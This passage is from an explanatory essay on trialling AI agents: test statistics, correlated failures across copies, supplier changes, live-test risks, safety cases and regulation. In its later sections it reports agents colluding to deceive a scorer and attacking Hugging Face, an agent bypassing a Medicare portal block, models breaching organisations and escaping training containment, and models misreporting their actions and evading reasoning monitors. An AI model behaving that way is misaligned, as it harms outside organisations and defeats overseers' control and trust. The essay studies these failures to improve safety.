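Each retry adds only about 69 tasks, which is little extra work compared with what the rule prevents. Most of the protection comes from making the first trial long enough. Lonkar's procedure similarly allows the *j*th test a chance of error proportional to 1/*j*², so the tenth test is allowed a hundredth of the first test's chance of error. The count never restarts, even after a rejection or a rollback. Otherwise a team could rename its project before the sixth attempt and return to the easy trial.

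The table is too pessimistic because it assumes that retraining never works. Suppose instead that retraining has an even chance of repairing the fault, and that a repaired agent fails once in 10,000 tasks. If the retrained agent completes 100 clean tasks, the chance that the fault remains is still about 27%. After 437 clean tasks, it is about 1%. A shop can also improve its odds by finding the cause of the failure before it retrains the agent.

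All of this requires an honest count of the versions tested. If a supplier tests five versions privately and shows the shop only the one that passed, the shop will see one clean record and have no reason to suspect that four others failed. The shop should ask how many versions the supplier tried, or run the decisive trial itself on requests the supplier has never seen.

### When the supplier changes the model

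A shop that rents its model may not know when its trial record stops applying, because the supplier can replace the weights, add a safety filter or alter the software that runs the model without changing the product name. Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester, quoted in IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, warns that even models from the same provider may react differently to the same prompt. He gives the example of a pricing agent that suddenly lowers a price and sells 10,000 of an item.

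The most useful protection is a fixed version of the model, which the supplier offers under its own dated name and promises not to alter. The shop can then decide when to switch to a newer version. The contract should state whether the promise covers the supplier's filters and software as well as the weights.

No supplier will keep a model available forever, so the shop also needs notice before a fixed version ends. A trial of 30,000 tasks takes 15 days if the new version handles every request, which fits into 30 days' notice, but it takes 150 days if the new version handles only 10% of them. Repairs can add more time. In the VentureBeat survey, 36% of the companies that replaced a model needed more than a month of extra technical work. Three to six months' notice would be more realistic for an agent that handles money. If a supplier has to fix a security flaw immediately, it should tell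 customers the same day so that the shop can go back to having its manager approve payments while it retests.

The shop can also look for changes that nobody announced. It could choose 200 past claims that the agent decided the same way in every repeated run, and replay them every night with tools that move no money. If a silent update changes the decision in a random 2% of such cases, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 decisions will change. A single changed decision may be chance, so the shop would rerun that claim several times before raising an alarm. This check can't find a change that affects only unusual requests, but it costs little and may show the shop the date its record stopped applying.

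The FDA's discussion paper raises the same concern for medical devices. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that makers may need to monitor the supplier's underlying model as well as their own product. The agency also discusses letting suppliers file information about a model directly with it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to show independently that its device is safe and effective. The refund shop is in a similar position. Its supplier may have tested the new model on millions of conversations, but not with the shop's tools, $100 rule or customers.

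## One trial for many copies

The supplier of the refund agent may sell it to hundreds of shops, and each shop may run many copies, meaning separate running instances of the same version. A trial of one copy is evidence about every copy, whereas an employer learns about only one clerk from a human clerk's probation. Copies that collect their own notes or are retrained separately become different from one another, and the original trial record then fits them less well.

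This makes a thorough trial much easier to afford. Suppose closely checking 30,000 tasks costs $60,000 in staff time. That is too much to spend on one clerk, but across 1,000 copies it comes to $60 each. Copies can also gather experience in parallel if there is enough work. The refund shop needs 15 days to receive 30,000 tasks, however many copies it runs, but ten such shops testing the same version would need only a day and a half. If the trial reveals a fault, the developer can fix it once and send the fix to every copy.

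Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), takes the advantage much further. He imagines a company copying its best engineers, with all their skill and judgement, and whole teams that have worked well together. The cost of training would be spread over so many copies that each could have very deep expertise, and a central model could absorb what all the copies learn. Patel is writing about future systems that can do almost any human job, and he is only 25% sure that the picture is roughly right. He doesn't discuss what happens if the engineer being copied has a flaw that nobody has noticed.

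### Ten faulty workers or a thousand

If a company employs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious fault, such as paying any claim that mentions a lawyer, about ten of them will have it. If the company instead runs 1,000 copies of one version of an agent, and that version has a 1% chance of the fault, either all the copies will have it or none will.

| | 1,000 people | 1,000 copies |
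|---|---|---|
| Average number with the fault | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody has it | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that more than 20 have it | Under 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance that all have it | Practically none | 1% |

In 99 cases out of 100, the copies turn out better than people because none of them is faulty. In the remaining case, all 1,000 are faulty, which is far worse than anything likely to happen with people. If ten clerks are faulty, 990 colleagues can take over their cases and correct their mistakes, but a company whose copies are all faulty has nobody to do this. The risk also returns with each new version, so a company that releases one a month has about an 11% chance of at least one faulty version in a year (1 − 0.99¹²).

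Real cases fall somewhere between the two columns. People who learned from the same misleading manual share its mistakes. Copies with the same fault still meet different customers, and each copy fails only when a case triggers the fault. A correlated failure, in which many copies fail at once, usually requires a shared trigger as well as a shared fault. Waymo's driverless taxis shared a trigger in December 2025, when a power failure in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. The cars froze and blocked other traffic, according to Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* Copies of a refund agent could share a trigger if a working fraud script spread online, or if the payment service started returning a new error message.

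### One fault in 3,067 cars

Waymo had already found a different fault that all its cars shared, which it described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American regulator of car safety. The cars had a feature that made them move on if they were obstructing a bus or another priority vehicle. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Together, the feature and the update could cause a car that had stopped for a school bus to classify itself as an obstruction and drive on before the bus had withdrawn its stop arm. Waymo reported that all 3,067 cars covered by the recall had the defect.

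The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on September 22. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, while investigating why such incidents had increased. The company began updating the cars on November 5 and had updated every one by November 17, eight weeks after the first known incident. By then the cars had received 12 traffic citations for the fault but had hit nobody. Correcting a habit in 3,067 human drivers would take much longer. Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, said human drivers in Austin, Texas, improperly passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year before a recent fall.

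The incidents continued after the update. By January 2026, CBS News had counted at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them since November 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo reported the update complete (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour significantly and had received no citations since March.

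NHTSA has not yet determined the causes, and at least one later incident looks different from the original fault. On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. These are preliminary findings from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the board that investigates transport accidents.

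An update can reach every copy and still fix only the fault that engineers have understood. Waymo's cars also share things outside their software, including the remote assistants and the questions the cars send them, and a weakness in any of these can affect the whole fleet. After a fix, a company should therefore keep counting every failure of the same kind, whatever its cause. If Waymo had counted only cases in which the software classified the car as obstructing a bus, it would have left out the January incident.

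### Buying from two suppliers

A shop could try to avoid shared faults by giving half its work to an agent from another supplier. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for the opposite situation, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that firms hiring with one shared algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each firm by itself. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, considered the effect on applicants, who may be rejected everywhere if a shared algorithm misjudges them. Similarly, if one copy of the refund shop's agent wrongly refuses a customer's honest claim, an appeal to another copy will probably fail for the same reason.

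*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the overall welfare lost to monoculture in one model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. But a few people can lose every time even when the overall loss is tolerable.

A second supplier helps less if the two agents tend to have the same faults. If each has a 1% chance of a serious fault and the two are independent, the chance that both have it is 0.01%. In general, the chance is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance for each agent and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance is 0.31%, which is about a third of the risk with a single supplier but 31 times the risk with two independent ones.

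Product pages don't list this correlation, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured something related, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers allowed for those similarities. So a shop that buys the two best agents may get less variety than one that buys a good agent and a mediocre one.

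Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers seem plausible to almost everyone. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounts for each model's own tendencies in choosing wrong answers. On 46 hard science questions, GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models still shared some confident errors, and all four models in the comparison got the same six questions wrong. However, the sample is small, and the overlap was not statistically significant for every pair.

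The 60% also doesn't reflect how often both models are wrong. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. They have 12 of these questions in common, and they give the same wrong answer to seven of the 12. By Kim and colleagues' measure, they agree 58% of the time (7 of 12). *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides by the number of questions that at least one model got wrong, which is 28 here, so the result is 25%. The second measure is more useful to the shop because it falls if the models rarely fail together.

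Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of the same applicants for the same job. If all the firms used one model, the same 75% of applicants would get no interviews. When 20 firms picked models at random, about 20% got none, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms had chosen applicants by lottery. These figures measure how much the firms agree, not how accurate they are, since 20 perfect judges would also reject the same 75%. They suggest that using different models lets some applicants rejected by one firm get an interview at another, though far fewer than independent judges would.

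This evidence all comes from exam questions and résumés, so it is only a rough guide to whether two refund agents would pay the same forged receipt. A second supplier's agent would also need its own trial. The findings apply to monitors as well. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A shop that uses one model to check another should prefer a monitor from a different developer and test it on known mistakes.

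### What 30,000 tasks from ten shops are worth

Suppose ten shops try the same agent, each gives it 3,000 tasks, and nobody finds a failure. If all 30,000 tasks were independent, the rule of three would put the highest plausible failure rate at one in 10,000. But tasks from the same shop are not independent, because they involve the same policy, products and kind of customer.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would carry as much information:

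effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of tasks, *m* the number from each shop, and *ρ* the correlation between failures in the same shop. With a correlation of only 0.01, the ten shops' 30,000 tasks provide as much information as 30,000 / (1 + 2,999 × 0.01) ≈ 970 independent tasks.

A correlation of 0.01 matters a great deal when failures are rare. If the agent fails once in 10,000 tasks overall, then after one failure in a shop, any other given task there has about a one in 100 chance of failing too. The divisor grows with *m* because each task shares its shop with 2,999 others whose results partly repeat the same information.

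| Shops | Tasks from each | Effective sample | Highest failure rate still plausible if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | About 970 | 0.31% |
| 100 | 300 | About 7,500 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 30 | About 23,300 | 0.013% |
| 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 0.01% |

More tasks from the same ten shops would hardly help. Even a million would count as fewer than 1,000 independent tasks, because the effective sample can never exceed the number of shops divided by the correlation. A supplier that wants a strong record should therefore run the trial in more shops rather than for longer. The last column is approximate because the formula is less accurate for very rare events than for averages. The shops also can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, which contains no failures to compare. They could estimate it from an earlier version's failures or the new version's small mistakes. Otherwise,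 they have to assume a cautious value.

Running copies in parallel also doesn't reveal problems that take time to appear. A thousand copies that each work for one day accumulate almost three years of work, but none has run for more than a day. If an agent's notes become misleading after three weeks, or it loses an instruction during a month-long dispute, all thousand trials will end too early to show it. The copies also all run on the same date. A trial in September includes no Christmas returns and will miss a new kind of fraud that appears in October. Some copies therefore have to stay on trial long enough for the slowest fault the shop is worried about to develop.

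### Failures that need many copies

Other faults appear only when several copies run at once, so they don't show up in a trial of one copy. One refund agent that retries a failed payment every second does little harm, but a thousand doing so may bring down the payment service.

A far more serious case began in July 2026, in an OpenAI test of hacking ability rather than in live use. The agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and trajectories. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

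OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. Many of those that looked for a way to cheat had accidentally received tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They organised joint projects to deceive the automatic scorer, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model, which METR suggests may explain why they understood one another's very terse messages.

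Few agents started anything themselves, but of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it, even though their reasoning acknowledged that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also risked failing their own task by running experiments to gain information for the others. METR thinks the group achieved things that a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have. It adds that the agents never found a general way to deceive the scorer in the period it studied, and that some of the coordination may have distracted them. The researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes, so the totals are more reliable than the details of who did what and why.

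OpenAI had received a warning on July 4, when heavy activity by its agents caused an outage in a shared internal system. The company paused several evaluations, worked on the security flaw it had found, and replaced the system with a fresh one, which erased the agents' earlier messages. It let tests restart on July 7, and by the following afternoon agents were writing to each other again. The repair had removed one route to excessive access, but agents still tended to look for help from other copies.

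Restarting with 100 agents would have limited the damage, but it might not have revealed the problem. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would open a forbidden channel unprompted, and the others would join once they found it. A trial with 100 agents would have about a 10% chance of including one that opens a channel, while a trial with 10,000 would almost certainly include one. The same version can therefore be safe in a small group and dangerous in a large one.

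### Limiting copies and testing groups

METR's investigation did not cover remedies, so the case for the following methods rests on arithmetic and on experience with ordinary software.

The shop can keep some copies on the old version. If 200 of its 1,000 copies stay behind, a fault introduced by the new version can affect at most 800, and the other 200 can take over the most urgent work. The shop can also compare the two versions, as in a canary release. Keeping old copies does not help with faults that both versions share, and it delays repairs for some customers. Waymo's last known citation for the original fault came on November 14, nine days after it began updating its cars.

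A cap on the number of copies limits the loss if all of them fail together. Suppose each copy could wrongly pay out $2,000 a day, the shop needs three days to notice and stop a fault, and it can bear a loss of $50,000. It should then start with no more than eight copies (50,000 / (2,000 × 3) is about 8.3). If better alarms cut the delay to one day, it can run 25 copies. The shop can also set a daily limit on refunds from all copies together, because with only a limit on each copy, the total can still grow as copies are added. Software outside the agents has to enforce both limits, since an agent may start others, as OpenAI's long-running model did.

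A shop can limit only the number of copies it runs itself. If 1,000 shops each start cautiously with eight copies, 8,000 begin work at once, and a swindler who finds a trick that works on one can use it on all of them. Only the supplier can see the total, so it should also admit customers in stages and warn the other shops when one reports a serious fault.

Finally, if copies will share systems or work together, the shop should put groups on trial as well as individuals. Patel expects companies to copy whole teams, in which case the team itself needs a record. A group trial can run in a sandbox with the same shared files, payment service and limits as the real shop. Staff can check whether two copies pay the same claim, overload a service, or communicate in ways nobody authorised. They can also plant a message that seems to come from another copy and proposes breaking a rule, then count how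 many copies go along with it, which saves waiting for the rare copy that would start something itself. In the Hugging Face incident, joining in was much more common than starting, so a modest trial could measure how often copies join.

Group trials produce evidence slowly, because the copies in a group influence one another and the whole group counts as one case. Ten clean trials with 100 copies each count as ten results rather than 1,000, and a serious failure could still occur in about one group in four. To guard against rare group failures, the shop has to rely more on separating the copies, by giving each its own credentials and storage and blocking any channel between them that the work does not require.

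## When a live trial puts outsiders at risk

A group trial in a sandbox can't hurt a customer. At the refund desk a mistake can cost someone money, and an agent with internet access can reach people who have never dealt with its owner. The argument for accepting this risk has four premises:

1. Some failures appear only in live use.
2. Limited exposure reveals them at a bearable cost.
3. Somebody will notice them.
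4. What the company learns will still apply when it gives the agent more work.

If all four hold, a company should try an agent on a little real work before giving it a lot. The idle-session bug in Claude Code and the misbehaviour of OpenAI's long-running model are good evidence that some failures escape tests. Monitoring the agent makes the company more likely to notice such failures. The company can also make the trial's lessons more likely to apply later by keeping the work, version and number of copies similar to those in the trial.

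The premise about losses is harder to defend because it ignores who bears them. A shop that runs a trial may accept the risk of losing $2,000 in return for what it learns, but its customers haven't agreed to the risk that the agent will send their addresses to a stranger.

### Tests that reached other people's systems

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal capability evaluation, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. When a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the block. It opened public and non-public files and apparently wrote files to an internal server.

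OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach for 54 days. OpenAI discovered it on August 11, then took another 30 days to tell the agency responsible for the portal, by email to a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his "extreme concern". The government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected platform. It also wants to know why its own systems missed the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health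 portal* (2026) reports.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on July 30. Its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some as early as April. A harmful program from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted attacks (Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*). An attempt may harm nobody, so these 19 instances aren't comparable with the three breaches.

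By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Developers were still evaluating the agents in the Australian case and in Anthropic's tests, but the agents were connected to real systems, so their actions had real consequences. Such an evaluation counts as live use, and so does having an agent work for the company's own staff. A shop that tests its refund agent on invented customers but leaves the email tool connected to its real mail server has unintentionally started a live trial.

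The first gate should therefore come before the first real connection, and monitoring and a stop control need to be working by then. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on internal use and its main training runs, and did not cover every run with tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards, and all evaluations that involve tools.

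### Who pays for the lesson

Suppose a trial is worth $100,000 to a company, costs it $20,000 in supervision and does $150,000 of damage to outsiders on average. Overall, the trial loses $70,000. But if the company doesn't have to pay for the damage, it gains $80,000 and will probably go ahead.

If the company has to pay for all the damage, it has a good reason to cancel the trial. But if outsiders discover only half of the damage, the company expects to pay $75,000, still gains $5,000 and may go ahead. Liability therefore deters harmful trials only to the extent that the damage is detected. Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI, so a duty to notify victims quickly matters as much as a duty to compensate them.

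People disagree about whether compensation is enough. The security researcher Sean Heelan argues that AI companies should train models this way only if they can guarantee no interference with public infrastructure or other businesses. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* but takes a softer view. Thezvi would accept some expected interference if the company could easily pay for the damage and did pay, but not if the damage might be unlimited. Compensation is reasonable when a website goes down for an hour, but it works less well when a medical record leaks, because money doesn't make the record private again.

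The refund shop can ask some outsiders for consent. It could tell customers that an agent is on trial and let them choose a human clerk instead. This could skew the evidence, since customers with complicated claims may prefer the clerk, and the agent's record would then come mostly from easy cases.

The shop can't ask for consent from people it doesn't know it will affect, such as a stranger whose card the agent charges by mistake, so it has to rely on software limits to protect them. If the agent can write only to the customer whose case it is handling, and can send money only to the card that paid for the order, most of its mistakes will affect the shop or customers who agreed to the trial.

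### The European rules on real-world testing

The European Union's AI Act has rules for testing AI systems on people before a developer sells them. Article 60 sets the conditions, and Article 61 covers consent. Both articles apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for recruitment, credit scoring and border control.

| Condition | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Plan | The developer describes the test's aims, methods, places, participants, duration and monitoring |
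| Approval | A national authority approves the test and the plan; where national law allows it, 30 days of silence counts as approval |
| Consent | Participants agree freely after learning what the test involves, and may leave at any time without giving a reason |
| Time limit | The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months, with a possible extension of six more |
| Reversibility | The developer must be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions |

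A police test does not need consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm the people involved. A developer must report serious incidents and remains liable for damage during the test.

Before the 2026 amendments, Article 60 covered only systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but its new provisions on real-world testing have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

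*Article 60a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets each member state decide whether to allow tests of AI in a further group of products, including cars, aircraft and trains. A state that allows them must first notify the European Commission of its framework, and the developer must agree a testing plan with an authority. The Commission had also proposed opening Article 60 to another group, including machinery and medical devices (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real world testing*).

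Article 60a carries over the conditions on consent and duration, but not the one on reversibility. That may be unavoidable, since some actions, such as a car turning left into traffic, can't be reversed. The frameworks must still ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, but this gives the people most exposed to an irreversible mistake only a general protection in place of a specific one.

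These rules don't cover most of the agents discussed so far. The list of high-risk uses doesn't include refund agents, and it doesn't include general research or programming agents unless their developers intend them for a listed use. The Act also defines the "subject" of a test as a person who participates in it. The owner of a website that an agent breaks into is not a participant, so the consent rule wouldn't have protected the victims of the 2026 incidents even if the tests had fallen under the Act. Other laws, such as those on data protection and computer crime, may still apply.

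The reversibility rule also fits agents poorly. It was written for systems that produce decisions, such as a refused refund, which a shop can overturn. It omits side effects, such as a letter that has already revealed a customer's address.

### Failures that leave no second attempt

Giving an agent only a small share of the work delays its first failure and reduces the number that follow, but it doesn't make the first one less severe. Staff can learn from a wrong refund, but if the agent shuts down a hospital's computers, patients may die before anyone can learn from the mistake.

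OpenAI uses five criteria to choose which dangers to prepare for in advance, and one is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable" (OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025)). A model at the level OpenAI calls High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the higher level, Critical, also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it (OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*). The Medicare breach shows why safeguards required only at release can come too late.

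Monitoring also helps less with sudden harm. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. This could stop a slow attempt to collect passwords, but an agent that deletes a database will have finished long before staff step in.

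David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and published his objections in *The Atlantic* on October 3. He argues that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" and that "the time for trial and error is over" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's error can't cause a catastrophe. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*).

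Robinson's argument is convincing for failures that nobody could repair, but it doesn't follow that a shop should stop learning from $20 refunds. Aviation also learns from accidents and near misses, so his comparison supports adding more protection before a failure rather than giving up on learning from experience.

### Arguing for safety before the work starts

An alternative to waiting for failures is to require a safety case first. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal for advanced AI, held that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

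Suppose the refund shop wants to claim that its agent won't send more than $100 to the wrong account. It could argue that the payment software accepts only the card used for the order, that a manager approves anything above $100, and that a monitor compares the names. It would need evidence that each protection works, such as the results of staff trying to get a wrong payment through. A trial record could be part of that evidence, but the shop can gather much of the rest without putting a customer's money at risk.

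A safety case that relies on three protections is easy to overstate. If each protection fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. But suppose all three rely on the shop's records, and one order in 1,000 has the wrong customer's details. All three would then fail together about once in 1,000 orders. Anyone reviewing a safety case should therefore look first for a weakness that the protections share.

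OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases on September 29. They cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines recommend records that agents can't alter, limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before the work stops, and a monitor that can pause a run automatically. They also call for written dissents and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

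By November 18, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before external use (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). However, OpenAI still decides whether its own evidence is good enough.

Outsiders have begun to check some of it. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its models and safeguards. Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developers' intentions:

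- Training did not reward it.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo may publish its conclusions. OpenAI can request cuts to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. However, thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

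### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

A safety requirement must be able to stop a developer from going ahead. That can mean interrupting training, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, or withholding a model, as it did once that year.

After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

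The next interruption began on September 20, when a model in training got out of its closed environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and running its most advanced models until October 1. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents look for ways out. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the research systems to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research later reported several more vulnerabilities (Singh, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

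The search is good evidence for requiring a safety case beforehand. OpenAI had already tightened its controls after July, and an argument that they were sufficient would have been wrong. That error could have been found without putting an outsider at risk. Training resumed without live internet access, in an "offline world" of saved web pages where agents can practise browsing (ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026)).

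In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model separate from those in the paused training. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI found the faults in testing and management acted on them, unlike with the flattering GPT-4o update.

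OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17 (Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)). According to its safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An equal score is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of alignment than it was for GPT-6 Astra.

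### What waiting costs

Delaying an agent's deployment can also harm people. Suppose the shop's staff wrongly refuse 3% of claims and the agent would wrongly refuse only 1%. With 2,000 claims a day, each day of delay leaves 40 more customers without money they are owed, or 600 over 15 days. A rule based only on the harm agents do would leave these customers out.

The harm from a delay depends on what people can use in the meantime. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, customers still had GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the difference between the two for less than two months. A delay would do much more harm if the agent were the first to do a job well, such as answering patients who now wait weeks for advice. Even then, an early release may harm different people from the ones it helps.

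Isolation also makes tests less informative. OpenAI cites its experience with the long-running model in support of iterative deployment. Saved web pages can't reply to an unexpected message or show how a site's owner would react. They could still have revealed the fault in the Medicare case, since a copy of a website can also refuse a request. But someone has to think of testing for a refusal, and the agent may recognise that the site is a copy. One compromise is to test the newest versions offline first, then let them use a few real websites whose owners have agreed to take part.

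Competition is the hardest objection to answer. If a careful company waits, a careless competitor's agents may end up doing the work. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That protects OpenAI's position, but it means one careless company could lead others to weaken their safeguards.

On November 30, OpenAI proposed common standards instead, citing the competitive disadvantage of its own pause as a reason. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability. The first level would depend on whether developers can monitor their models reliably (News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)).

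OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence doesn't settle who would enforce them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify those OpenAI has published.

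Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt OpenAI's development of ChatGPT until independent parties approve its safeguards. The order would leave OpenAI's rivals free to continue, and OpenAI responded that it was open to state policies covering the whole industry.

Some companies have waited without a common rule requiring it. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and it still released a new flagship model in November. A leading company can apparently survive a delay of a few weeks, but these short delays are weak evidence of what it would lose by waiting a year for a convincing safety case.
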